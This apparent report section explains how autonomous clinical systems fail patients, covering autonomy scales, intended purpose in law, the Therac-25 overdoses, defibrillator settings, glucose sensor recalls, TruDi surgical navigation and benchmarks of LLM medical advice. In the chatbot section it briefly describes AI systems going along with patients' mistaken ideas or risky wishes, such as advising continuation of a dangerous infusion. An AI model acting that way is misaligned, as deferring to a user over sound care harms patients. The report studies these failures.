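# When Autonomous Clinical AI Harms Patients: Detecting, Classifying and Escalating Failures

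## What it means for a clinical system to fail its purpose

An autonomous clinical system is software or a device that makes or carries out a decision about a patient's care without a clinician first approving it. For example, an implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes deadly, before a doctor could approve it. Another example is an insulin pump that sets its own dose from a glucose sensor. Some newer systems diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, sort callers by urgency, or counsel people in distress. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. A semi-autonomous system proposes or guides an action, and a clinician approves it or can step in.

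By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring such devices after release. Any of them can harm a patient, but harm alone does not show that a system has failed. Most treatments that help people also harm a few of them. For example, a defibrillator that occasionally shocks a healthy heart rhythm can still be well worth wearing.

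A clinical system fails its purpose when it leaves patients worse off than they would be if it achieved its stated purpose, even if no part of it malfunctioned. The stated purpose is the benefit, the patients and the conditions of use that the maker or operator has declared. Judging whether a system has failed starts with that declaration and with how much of the decision the system makes alone.

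### Degrees of autonomy

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set US doctors use for billing, sorts clinical software by autonomy into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes, and divides the autonomous class into three levels.

| Class | What the software puts out | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score or conclusion derived from it | Interprets the data and reports on it |
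| Augmentative | A new quantity or category, such as a risk score | Draws the conclusion |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable chance to cancel it first, for instance after an alert |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance, usually over many actions, and can intervene |

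The previous edition, the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), classified an algorithm that assesses an electrocardiogram for risk of heart dysfunction as assistive, an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed coronary artery as augmentative, and retinal imaging as autonomous. The association revised the definitions in May 2026 because applicants could not tell where the boundaries between classes were. Its announcement, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, reports 43 codes with a class, up from one in 2021. Some of the 43 are for insulin dosing.

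The word "autonomous" can mislead here because it doesn't fit every level equally well. At Level I, a physician still decides, so the system is semi-autonomous in the sense defined above. Level III is autonomous on any definition. Level II falls in between because the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so the degree of supervision depends on whether anybody reads the alert.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common guidance, classifies software by what the user has to do. IMDRF (2025) includes a class, absent from the billing scale, for software that is autonomous only some of the time. Its example is a program that filters out normal findings and sends the abnormal ones to a clinician for review, so no clinician sees a patient whom the software wrongly files as normal. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on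 clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, similarly criticise "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the system runs independently and experts take over the hard cases. They compare the expert to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office door. This kind of oversight depends on the software recognising its own limits, which they think current AI does badly.

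None of these scales measures danger. A Level III system that adjusts a dose in small steps may be safer than an augmentative score that every doctor on a ward trusts.

### Intended use and intended purpose

United States law has its own version of a stated purpose. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a product's intended uses as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent can include labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. But a company's knowledge that doctors use its approved device for something else does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

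The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), its main law on medical devices, defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions, promotional and sales material, and clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence). European Union law also forbids advertising that suggests other uses. Sales brochures count under both the European and American tests, but the European test ties the manufacturer more closely to its documents, with less room for inference from its conduct.

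Under the European regulation, a device performs well if it does what its manufacturer said it was for, so a manufacturer that promises little can hardly fall short. Other provisions partly make up for this weakness. The European Union's *General Safety and Performance Requirements* (2020) allow only risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients, given the state of the art. The 2017 regulation also defines clinical benefit by outcomes that matter to patients, but the same definition accepts "a positive impact on patient management". A program could arguably meet that definition by shortening a clinic's queue without improving anyone's health.

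### Writing a purpose that can be tested

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises makers to ask whether they could run a trial that would show the device meeting its intended purpose. If they couldn't, the purpose is probably a bad one. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) uses the example of a fictional product for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The maker's first draft of the purpose says that the software monitors the disease in patients with diabetes and alerts users when to refer them. But the software's training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. If a maker doesn't specify the population, the MHRA assumes the widest one possible, and the maker must provide evidence for all of it.

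The rewritten version specifies that trained optometrists will use the system with particular scanners to detect stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. It also commits the maker to at least 97% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test finds) and 88% specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears), so an evaluator can now show if the maker's claims are false.

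That is a large improvement, and it is still a promise about photographs. It leaves open whether anyone keeps their sight, what care the software replaces, and how much harm the maker thinks acceptable. The seven elements that IMDRF lists for a statement of intended use have the same gap. They cover medical purpose, disease, patients, users, setting, contraindications and function, while the question of whether the software replaces current practice comes up only in a separate device description. A fuller purpose for the invented product might read:

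> The software is for adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes whose eyes are photographed by trained optometrists on the named scanners. Compared with yearly grading by human readers, it will reduce the share of these patients who lose their sight within five years by at least a tenth. It will miss at most 3 in 100 of those who have early retinopathy and needlessly refer at most 12 in 100 of those who do not.

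The five-year target and the human readers are invented for illustration. The last two figures are the MHRA's percentages stated the other way round. The statement now includes the patients, conditions of use, a health outcome, a comparator and an accepted harm.

The conditions of use deserve more care than they usually get. In another of the MHRA's invented cases, a company offers general practitioners a tool for detecting gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. Its evidence came from one centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers used one type of machine and more than 80% of the patients were women. The regulator makes the company test the tool with general practitioners and narrow the age range, and authorisation comes two years late.

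The comparator is the care that patients would have had without the system, and people can disagree in good faith about what that is. For a chatbot that renews prescriptions, it might be a visit to a doctor, or it might be running out of tablets because no appointment was available. The same chatbot could look unsafe compared with a doctor's visit but helpful compared with going without tablets, so the maker should have to name the comparator before the results come in.

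### Expected net benefit

With a comparator fixed, the benefit of a system has a simple formula. List every outcome a patient might have. Let *v* be the value of an outcome, *p* its probability with the system and *q* its probability under the comparator. Then, summing over all the outcomes:

Expected net benefit = Σ *p·v* − Σ *q·v*

In a hypothetical screening programme for 10,000 people, 1%, or 100, have the disease. The software finds 90 of them and raises a false alarm for 12% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 1,188. The human readers it is compared with find 80 cases and raise 495 false alarms. If each case found adds 100 points, each false alarm subtracts one, and other outcomes count as zero, the software scores 9,000 − 1,188 = 7,812 and the readers score 8,000 − 495 = 7,505. The software is ahead by 307 points per 10,000 people, or about 0.03 points per person screened.

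The hard part is choosing the point values. If a false alarm loses two points because it leads to a painful biopsy, the readers win by 386 points, even though the software hasn't changed. The stated purpose should therefore include the accepted harm, so that patients and regulators can dispute it in advance.

A system can also fall short of its declared performance and still serve patients better than the alternative. Had the software found only 88 of the 100 cases, it would have missed its declared sensitivity of 90%, but patients would still have been better off than with human readers, by 107 points. Switching it off would have harmed them. A reviewer deciding whether a system may keep running therefore needs to compare it with the alternative as well as with its declared performance.

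### One lost eye, five explanations

A woman with early retinopathy is screened with the retinal software, gets no treatment, and loses sight that treatment would have saved. This could have happened in at least five ways.

The software may have malfunctioned, meaning that it did not meet its own specification, perhaps because an update garbled the images. Real cases are fairly easy to recognise. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reviews FDA incident reports on devices with AI functions and identifies two about a platform for monitoring patients' heart signals remotely. In both, emergency alerts had not reached the people meant to get them.

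She may instead be one of the 3 in 100 people the maker declared the software would miss. When an error falls within the declared rate, somebody accepted the harm in advance on the patient's behalf, and engineers will find no fault to repair. If the output is a probability, it can be hard to tell whether an error occurred at all. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show the device was wrong, because its estimate left a 20% chance of no disease.

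A third possibility is that the software worked exactly as its developers specified, but they specified the wrong goal. Suppose they trained it to predict whether a human grader would refer the patient, because hospitals have records of referrals but seldom of who went blind years later. If the graders tended to overlook her kind of lesion, software that matches their decisions perfectly will miss it too and still get excellent test scores. Referral here is a surrogate measure, an easily measured stand-in for the health outcome that matters. A renewal service judged by the number of prescriptions it issues on time has the same weakness, since the number goes up even when the drug no longer suits the patient. Software can also come to rely on a stand-in during training without anyone choosing it. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that has come to rely on the contrast between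 a mole and the skin around it, and so flags harmless moles on pale patients.

She may also have been outside the stated purpose because she was 75 years old, for example, or had type 1 diabetes. Sometimes a hospital deliberately takes a tool outside its purpose, as when staff use triage software tested on general admissions to manage the queue for intensive care. Sometimes the patients change without anyone deciding to use the tool differently. Products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can themselves go beyond their purpose, because they will answer nearly any question. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises a February 2026 workshop that discussed this problem. Participants thought that disclaimers gave too little protection and wanted technical limits built in, but they recognised that a user blocked by a regulated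 tool can take the same question to a general chatbot with no such limits. They also doubted that lay users could tell when a product had gone beyond its purpose.

Finally, the software may have flagged her correctly, but the letter may have gone to an old address. Failures in the surrounding care are common in the records that Babic and colleagues read. In one from January 2019, a patient got a false negative from a heart-flow analysis and later developed serious chest pain. The company traced the error to an analyst and found that the software had worked, but the report still went into the database as a device injury. People can also misread a correct output. Babic and colleagues imagine a diabetes program that gives risk as log odds, which few people can convert into a probability, so its users make wrong diagnoses.

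Of the five cases, only the wrong target is clearly a failure of purpose, even though nothing broke. The error within the declared rate is not one. A malfunction is one only if it leaves patients worse off than the maker promised, which may not happen if staff catch the fault in time. Use outside the purpose is harder to classify because the maker promised that patient nothing. The harm is real, but the failure lies with whoever let the system be used on her. The lost letter is a failure of purpose if the maker promised that fewer people would lose their sight, because delivering the letter is then part of the system's purpose, but not if the maker promised only accurate photographs. Purposes written in terms of health cover steps like delivery, which is a good reason to prefer them.

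### Ten misses or twenty

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 people have the disease, so a declared sensitivity of 90% implies ten expected misses. If the software misses twenty, its real sensitivity is 80% and the maker's claim is false. On the points scale used earlier, patients do 693 points worse than they would have with human readers. This is a failure of purpose, but nobody can identify which ten patients were the extra misses. Each of the twenty files records a person with the disease and an output of "no disease", and any of them would look ordinary in a programme that missed only ten.

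When a system misses twice as many cases as its declared sensitivity implies, reviewing the misses one at a time won't reveal the failure. An investigator can mark each one "within the declared error rate" with good reason and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the excess appears only in the total. Half the misses would not have happened at the declared sensitivity, so the most anyone can say about a single patient is that there is roughly an even chance the miss was avoidable.

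The number of misses depends partly on chance. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% will miss twenty or more of 100 cases in about one in 500 such programmes, so twenty misses are strong evidence of a problem. It will miss fourteen or more in about one in eight, but fourteen is also the number at which, on the same points, the software falls behind the human readers. We therefore cannot tell from one round of screening whether fourteen misses were due to chance or the programme is slightly worse than the care it replaced.

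A system can fail its purpose even when it misses only the ten cases expected. Suppose 20 of the 100 people with the disease belong to one ethnic group, and eight of the ten missed cases are in that group. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, as declared, but sensitivity for that group is only 60%. The MHRA wants evidence that a product is safe and effective across the whole intended population, and by that standard this system has failed part of that population.

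Reporting is harder still, because somebody first has to notice the failure. The software has cleared 8,732 people, including twenty who have the disease, and those twenty have no reason to complain because they have just been told they are well. If the programme runs across twenty clinics of equal size, each clinic has an average of one miss instead of the expected 0.5, a difference no doctor there would find odd. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents*, a project on how health services can learn from failures in autonomous systems, uses this kind of failure, missed diagnoses across many patients, as its example of a major failure to rehearse.

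Incident databases mostly collect single events. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database and found that none gave the event's location, so an analyst could not group the misses by clinic. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so twenty misses could mean a very high error rate or a very low one. Afdideh and colleagues add that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event.

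One law does address the number of errors directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), which covers tests on blood, tissue and other samples, exempts manufacturers from reporting "expected erroneous results" individually as serious incidents, but requires them to report any significant increase in such results over the device's stated performance. If ten misses were expected, for example, they would need no individual reports, but twenty would require a report on the trend. The rule can work only if someone finds out who really had the disease and the manufacturer has stated the test's sensitivity.

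## Failures in devices that deliver or guide treatment

When a device that delivers treatment fails, the patient often feels it at once, as a burn, a shock or a collapse, whereas a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed. Recognising the device failure can still take years, because the patients are already ill and their injuries have other possible causes. A hospital physicist exposed one fault in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine by learning to type fast enough to trigger it. Cardiologists needed a randomised trial to learn that the usual settings of implanted defibrillators were increasing deaths. Nobody has yet shown whether the TruDi surgical navigation system was at fault for patients' injuries.

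### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deep ones with X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

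The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal. The software checked the entries against the settings in the room, set the strength of the beam and rotated a turntable that carried different equipment for each mode. In electron mode, magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target and passed through a filter that absorbed much of it, so the beam had to be about a hundred times stronger. Chambers on the turntable measured the dose, and the software switched the beam off when the dose was complete. The main danger was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

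On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets and checked for edits only at the start. One part of the program therefore moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing in the program checked that the two matched. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to proceed. The dose reading was falsely low because the beam had saturated the measuring chambers. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an old unit of absorbed radiation), against a prescription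 of 180. The patient died five months later.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, while the turntable was still in the position for aiming a light at the patient, and the full beam came on. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

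By then AECL had denied for a year and a half that such overdoses were possible. The first injured patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this could not have happened. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers said no. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude".

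That figure misled the hospital in Yakima, where an earlier overdose, in December 1985, left a patient with a striped burn. The physicist later wrote that such an improvement had made a malfunction seem impossible. Staff x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL administrators must also have known of a lawsuit by the Georgia patient.

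Three weeks after the first accident in Tyler, the same operator made the same quick correction and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the keystrokes with the operator until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. A manufacturer's failure to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist, particularly when its engineers don't work as fast as the machine's daily operators.

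As a first remedy, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. Hospitals kept using the machine while AECL and the agency negotiated over repairs, and the second Yakima overdose happened during those negotiations. In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The eventual repairs included a circuit that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

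The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class of students began typing in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The comparison suggests that the Therac-25's missing hardware protection mattered more than the programming error. In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) adds that coding errors rarely cause accidents. In almost all other accidents involving software, she writes, the requirements were wrong, so software that met them perfectly could still do harm.

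### Implantable defibrillators

Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) show how that can happen. An ICD is meant to prevent sudden death from a dangerously fast rhythm in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Its wires pick up the heart's electrical signals, and the device measures the time between beats. If the rate stays above a threshold for a set time, the device begins treatment. With some settings, it first checks the pattern of beats to rule out a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, which is seldom deadly. It usually tries a painless burst of rapid pacing, then gives a shock if the pacing fails. A doctor sets the thresholds and delays in advance.

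Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, count a shock as inappropriate if something other than a dangerous ventricular rhythm triggered it. The usual trigger is a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, though electrical noise or a misread signal can also cause a shock. A shock can be appropriate by this definition and still be unnecessary, because some fast ventricular rhythms stop by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, points out that ending such a rhythm shows that the device works technically, but not that the patient would have died without the shock. The number of appropriate shocks is therefore only a surrogate measure of lives saved.

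The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether devices were treating too readily. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients, all receiving a first device as a precaution, to one of three groups. The devices differed in how long they waited before treating a fast rhythm:

| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
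| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

An independent panel judged whether each treatment had been appropriate. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014), the rate of first inappropriate treatment (pacing or shock) was 79% lower in the high-rate group and 76% lower in the delayed group than in the conventional group. The death rate was 55% lower with the high-rate settings (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%) and 44% lower with the delayed settings, though the interval for the delayed settings narrowly included no difference.

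The panel's counts of appropriate pacing also fell, from 111 in the conventional group to 38 in the high-rate group and 20 in the delayed group. Yet fewer patients died when treatment was withheld or delayed, so many of those rhythms must have stopped without help. The reason the extra treatment was deadly is less clear. Shocks can injure heart muscle, but the new settings reduced pacing far more than shocks, which led the American College of Cardiology's reviewer to suspect that needless pacing does more damage than cardiologists had thought. Fainting, a sign that a device may be waiting too long, was not significantly more common with the high-rate settings, but the confidence interval included more than a doubling.

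A cardiologist investigating a single death in the conventional group would have found only a sick heart and an ICD that met its specification. In an earlier trial, MADIT-II, patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die, but *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* notes that atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, could explain part of the difference. It triggers many of these shocks and is more common in sicker patients. Randomisation in the later trial ruled out that explanation. Whether the conventional settings amounted to a failure of purpose depends on what they are compared with. Other trials had shown that ICDs reduce deaths compared with having no device, so patients on conventional settings probably still benefited, though less than they could have.

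In 2015 an international panel recommended high heart-rate thresholds and long delays before treatment for every manufacturer's devices, although the trials had tested such settings in only some of them. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017) describes ten patients at four institutions whose normally functioning ICDs failed to treat ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest heart rhythm, in time. Five of them died. The paper reports that the generic thresholds had interacted with features specific to each manufacturer, such as the rules for deciding that an episode is over. Untreated fibrillation in devices with the recommended settings accounted for 56% of sudden deaths and 11% of all deaths in the study period.

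The panel revised its settings to reduce such events but kept the strategy. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) argue in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* that incident records are lopsided, because a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it, while doctors document in detail every case in which a device fails to treat a deadly rhythm. They are right that ten cases cannot outweigh a randomised trial of 1,500 patients. But the cases did reveal what happens when doctors copy settings to a device on which nobody had tested them, which the trial could not.

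Practice seems to have improved since then, although the evidence does not come from a randomised trial. Frodi and colleagues followed 2,998 patients in Copenhagen for a median of 4.3 years. One in 36 patients who received their ICD between 2010 and 2015 had an inappropriate shock within about four years, compared with one in 86 of those who received it later. Appropriate shocks also fell, from one patient in eight to one in fifteen. Better heart drugs may explain part of both declines.

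A new device design can bring back the problem of inappropriate shocks. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* reports results from the main study of a defibrillator whose wire lies under the breastbone instead of inside the heart. In that study, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock within one year and 17.5% within three. About half of those episodes occurred because the device picked up signals from the heart's upper chambers and counted them as extra beats. The manufacturer has since added an algorithm to filter out these signals, which lowered the rate of inappropriate shocks by 29% in a simulation on the study's recordings.

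### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system is meant to keep the blood glucose of a person with diabetes within a target range. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. An algorithm predicts future levels and compares them with the target, and the pump then gives more insulin, less or none. The system corrects most of its own mistakes because the next reading reflects the effect of the last dose. If a dose is slightly too large, glucose falls and the algorithm cuts back. The system cannot correct for a sensor that is consistently wrong, because every later decision relies on that sensor's readings.

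Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. If the sensor wrongly reads 200, a simple correction dose is (200 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2.25 units. That dose would lower glucose by 90, to 30, which can cause seizures and unconsciousness. Real systems cap such corrections or spread them out, so the patient has more time to notice, but a lasting sensor error can still cause the same harm.

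A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite harm, high blood glucose. If it always reads 60 mg/dL too low, the loop holds the sensor reading at 110 while the patient's actual glucose is 170. With a larger error, the pump may stop insulin altogether, and within hours the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

In November 2025 Abbott told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low readings. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* puts the recall in the agency's most serious class and gives Abbott's count as of 7 January 2026 as 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. Eight weeks earlier the count was 736 injuries and the same seven deaths, according to the alert reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *Glucose Monitor Sensor Issue from Abbott Diabetes Care*. The increase may include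 late reports of older injuries. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that some 60 of the injuries known in December had happened in the United States, none of them fatal. NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* reported that Abbott traced the fault to a single production line.

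These counts do not show how many people were harmed by automated dosing. The sensors can send readings to a connected insulin pump, but many patients use them alone and choose their own doses. The harm that the FDA describes comes from patients' decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin after a false low reading. A connected pump would cut the insulin without anyone deciding to. The remedy was to discard and replace the affected sensors. Until then, patients were to use a fingerstick meter whenever a reading did not match their symptoms, which does little to protect someone who is asleep while the pump adjusts the dose.

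Libre 3 sensors recalled earlier, in July 2024, posed the opposite danger. The FDA warned of severe low blood sugar, which a falsely high reading would produce. Cardiovascular Business' *Sensor issue with Abbott CGMs ruled a Class I recall* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths.

There is good evidence that automation helps. In randomised trials, people with automated delivery have spent more of the day in the target range than people who adjusted their own doses, often by two hours or more. However, time in range is a surrogate measure, and a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss a defect in one production line. The recall figures lack a comparator, and people who dose themselves from fingerstick tests also have severe highs and lows. The recall is a strong reason to stop using the affected sensors, but not much of an argument against automated dosing. It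 does show why these systems need a check that doesn't depend on the sensor, much as the Therac-25 needed one that didn't depend on its software.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The system is semi-autonomous because the surgeon moves the instrument, checking the screen between movements. But if the screen shows the wrong position, a surgeon who trusts it can pierce the base of the skull or injure a carotid artery, which supplies the brain.

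Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change, and at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One describes a leak of the fluid around the brain and another a puncture of the skull base. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery.

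Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that the company wanted AI "as a marketing tool" and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury.

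Integra is right about what a single report can prove. The change in the totals is harder to dismiss, but interpreting it requires knowing how often surgeons used the device. If they had used it equally often every year and the risk had stayed the same, eleven injuries would split as unevenly as one before the change and ten after it only about 2% of the time. If use doubled after 2021, the chance rises to about 15%, which is not very surprising. Reports of all kinds rose from fewer than three a year to at least 25, and use would have had to grow about ninefold to explain that rise by itself. Staff may also have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event.

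Even if risk did rise, the AI might not be the cause, because other parts of the system or its users may have changed at the same time. Investigation can also greatly reduce the number of failures attributed to a device. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that the device had missed only one, but this is the manufacturer's own judgement, and it declined to explain every case fully.

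The TruDi counts justify an investigation, but they cannot establish whether the AI contributed to the injuries. Investigators would need the number of operations with each version of the software and, for each injury, a record of where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was. If hospitals installed the new version at different times, comparing their injury rates before and after installation would help to separate the effect of the AI from that of increased use.

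## Failures in AI systems that advise, triage and counsel

A chatbot that gives medical advice harms patients indirectly, when they or their doctors act on a bad answer. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give answers that people rate highly. No specification lists the right answer to every question, so the word "malfunction", which describes the failure of the Therac-25's counter, seldom applies to a chatbot's bad answer.

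An AI system's answer may leave out a test the patient needed, make an emergency sound as if it can wait, or contain an invented fact about a drug. The system may also adopt a mistaken idea from the person asking, or go along with a request a good clinician would refuse. Often it answers without a fact it needs. When a patient alone at home asks whether to go to hospital, no clinician sees the reply first, so the system is autonomous even though it only writes.

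### Errors of omission

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; latest version summer 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of these errors. Its benchmark, NOHARM, is based on 100 electronic consultations at Stanford in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists about real patients. The team disguised the patients and made ten variants of each case, changing incidental details but not the right advice. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.

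Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting it could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Language models then matched each system's written advice to these actions, and their matches agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but errors of commission could also be serious, as in the case of a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted dangerously to an infusion of her cancer drug but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting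 her oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, cited her wishes and advised going ahead with precautions.

For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. Such an adviser can only make errors of omission, so only about 37% of the cases contained an action that was dangerous to leave out. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a vital action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of the cases that had one.

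Doing nothing is too easy a standard to beat, though, because these patients already had a doctor, who had written to ask for advice and would have done something in the meantime.

Omissions are dangerous partly because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one, so a missing step is harder for a doctor to catch than a wrong drug. The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor giving brief advice might not spell out either. The severe omissions are harder to dismiss because three physicians had to agree on each.

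Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 practising generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a chat window to GPT-5.4 for two, and any resources they liked for the other two. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but many models working alone still outscored the physicians. The chat records suggest that this was because physicians who used AI sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left good recommendations out of their plans. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own.

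That last comparison slightly favours the AI, because the score rewards completeness and the raters ignored cost. Language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, according to research cited in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026). In the paper's own study, conducted at Google, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios. Seeing an AI system's recommendations raised the share of plans that followed guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%, largely because the physicians left less out. So doctors also omit a good deal, and a model that omits a lot itself can still improve their plans.

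### Medication reviews in the NHS

The NOHARM team added missing details to its cases so that every question could be answered, but real records can lack those details. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines and propose a remedy. A service that renews prescriptions has to make some of the same judgements.

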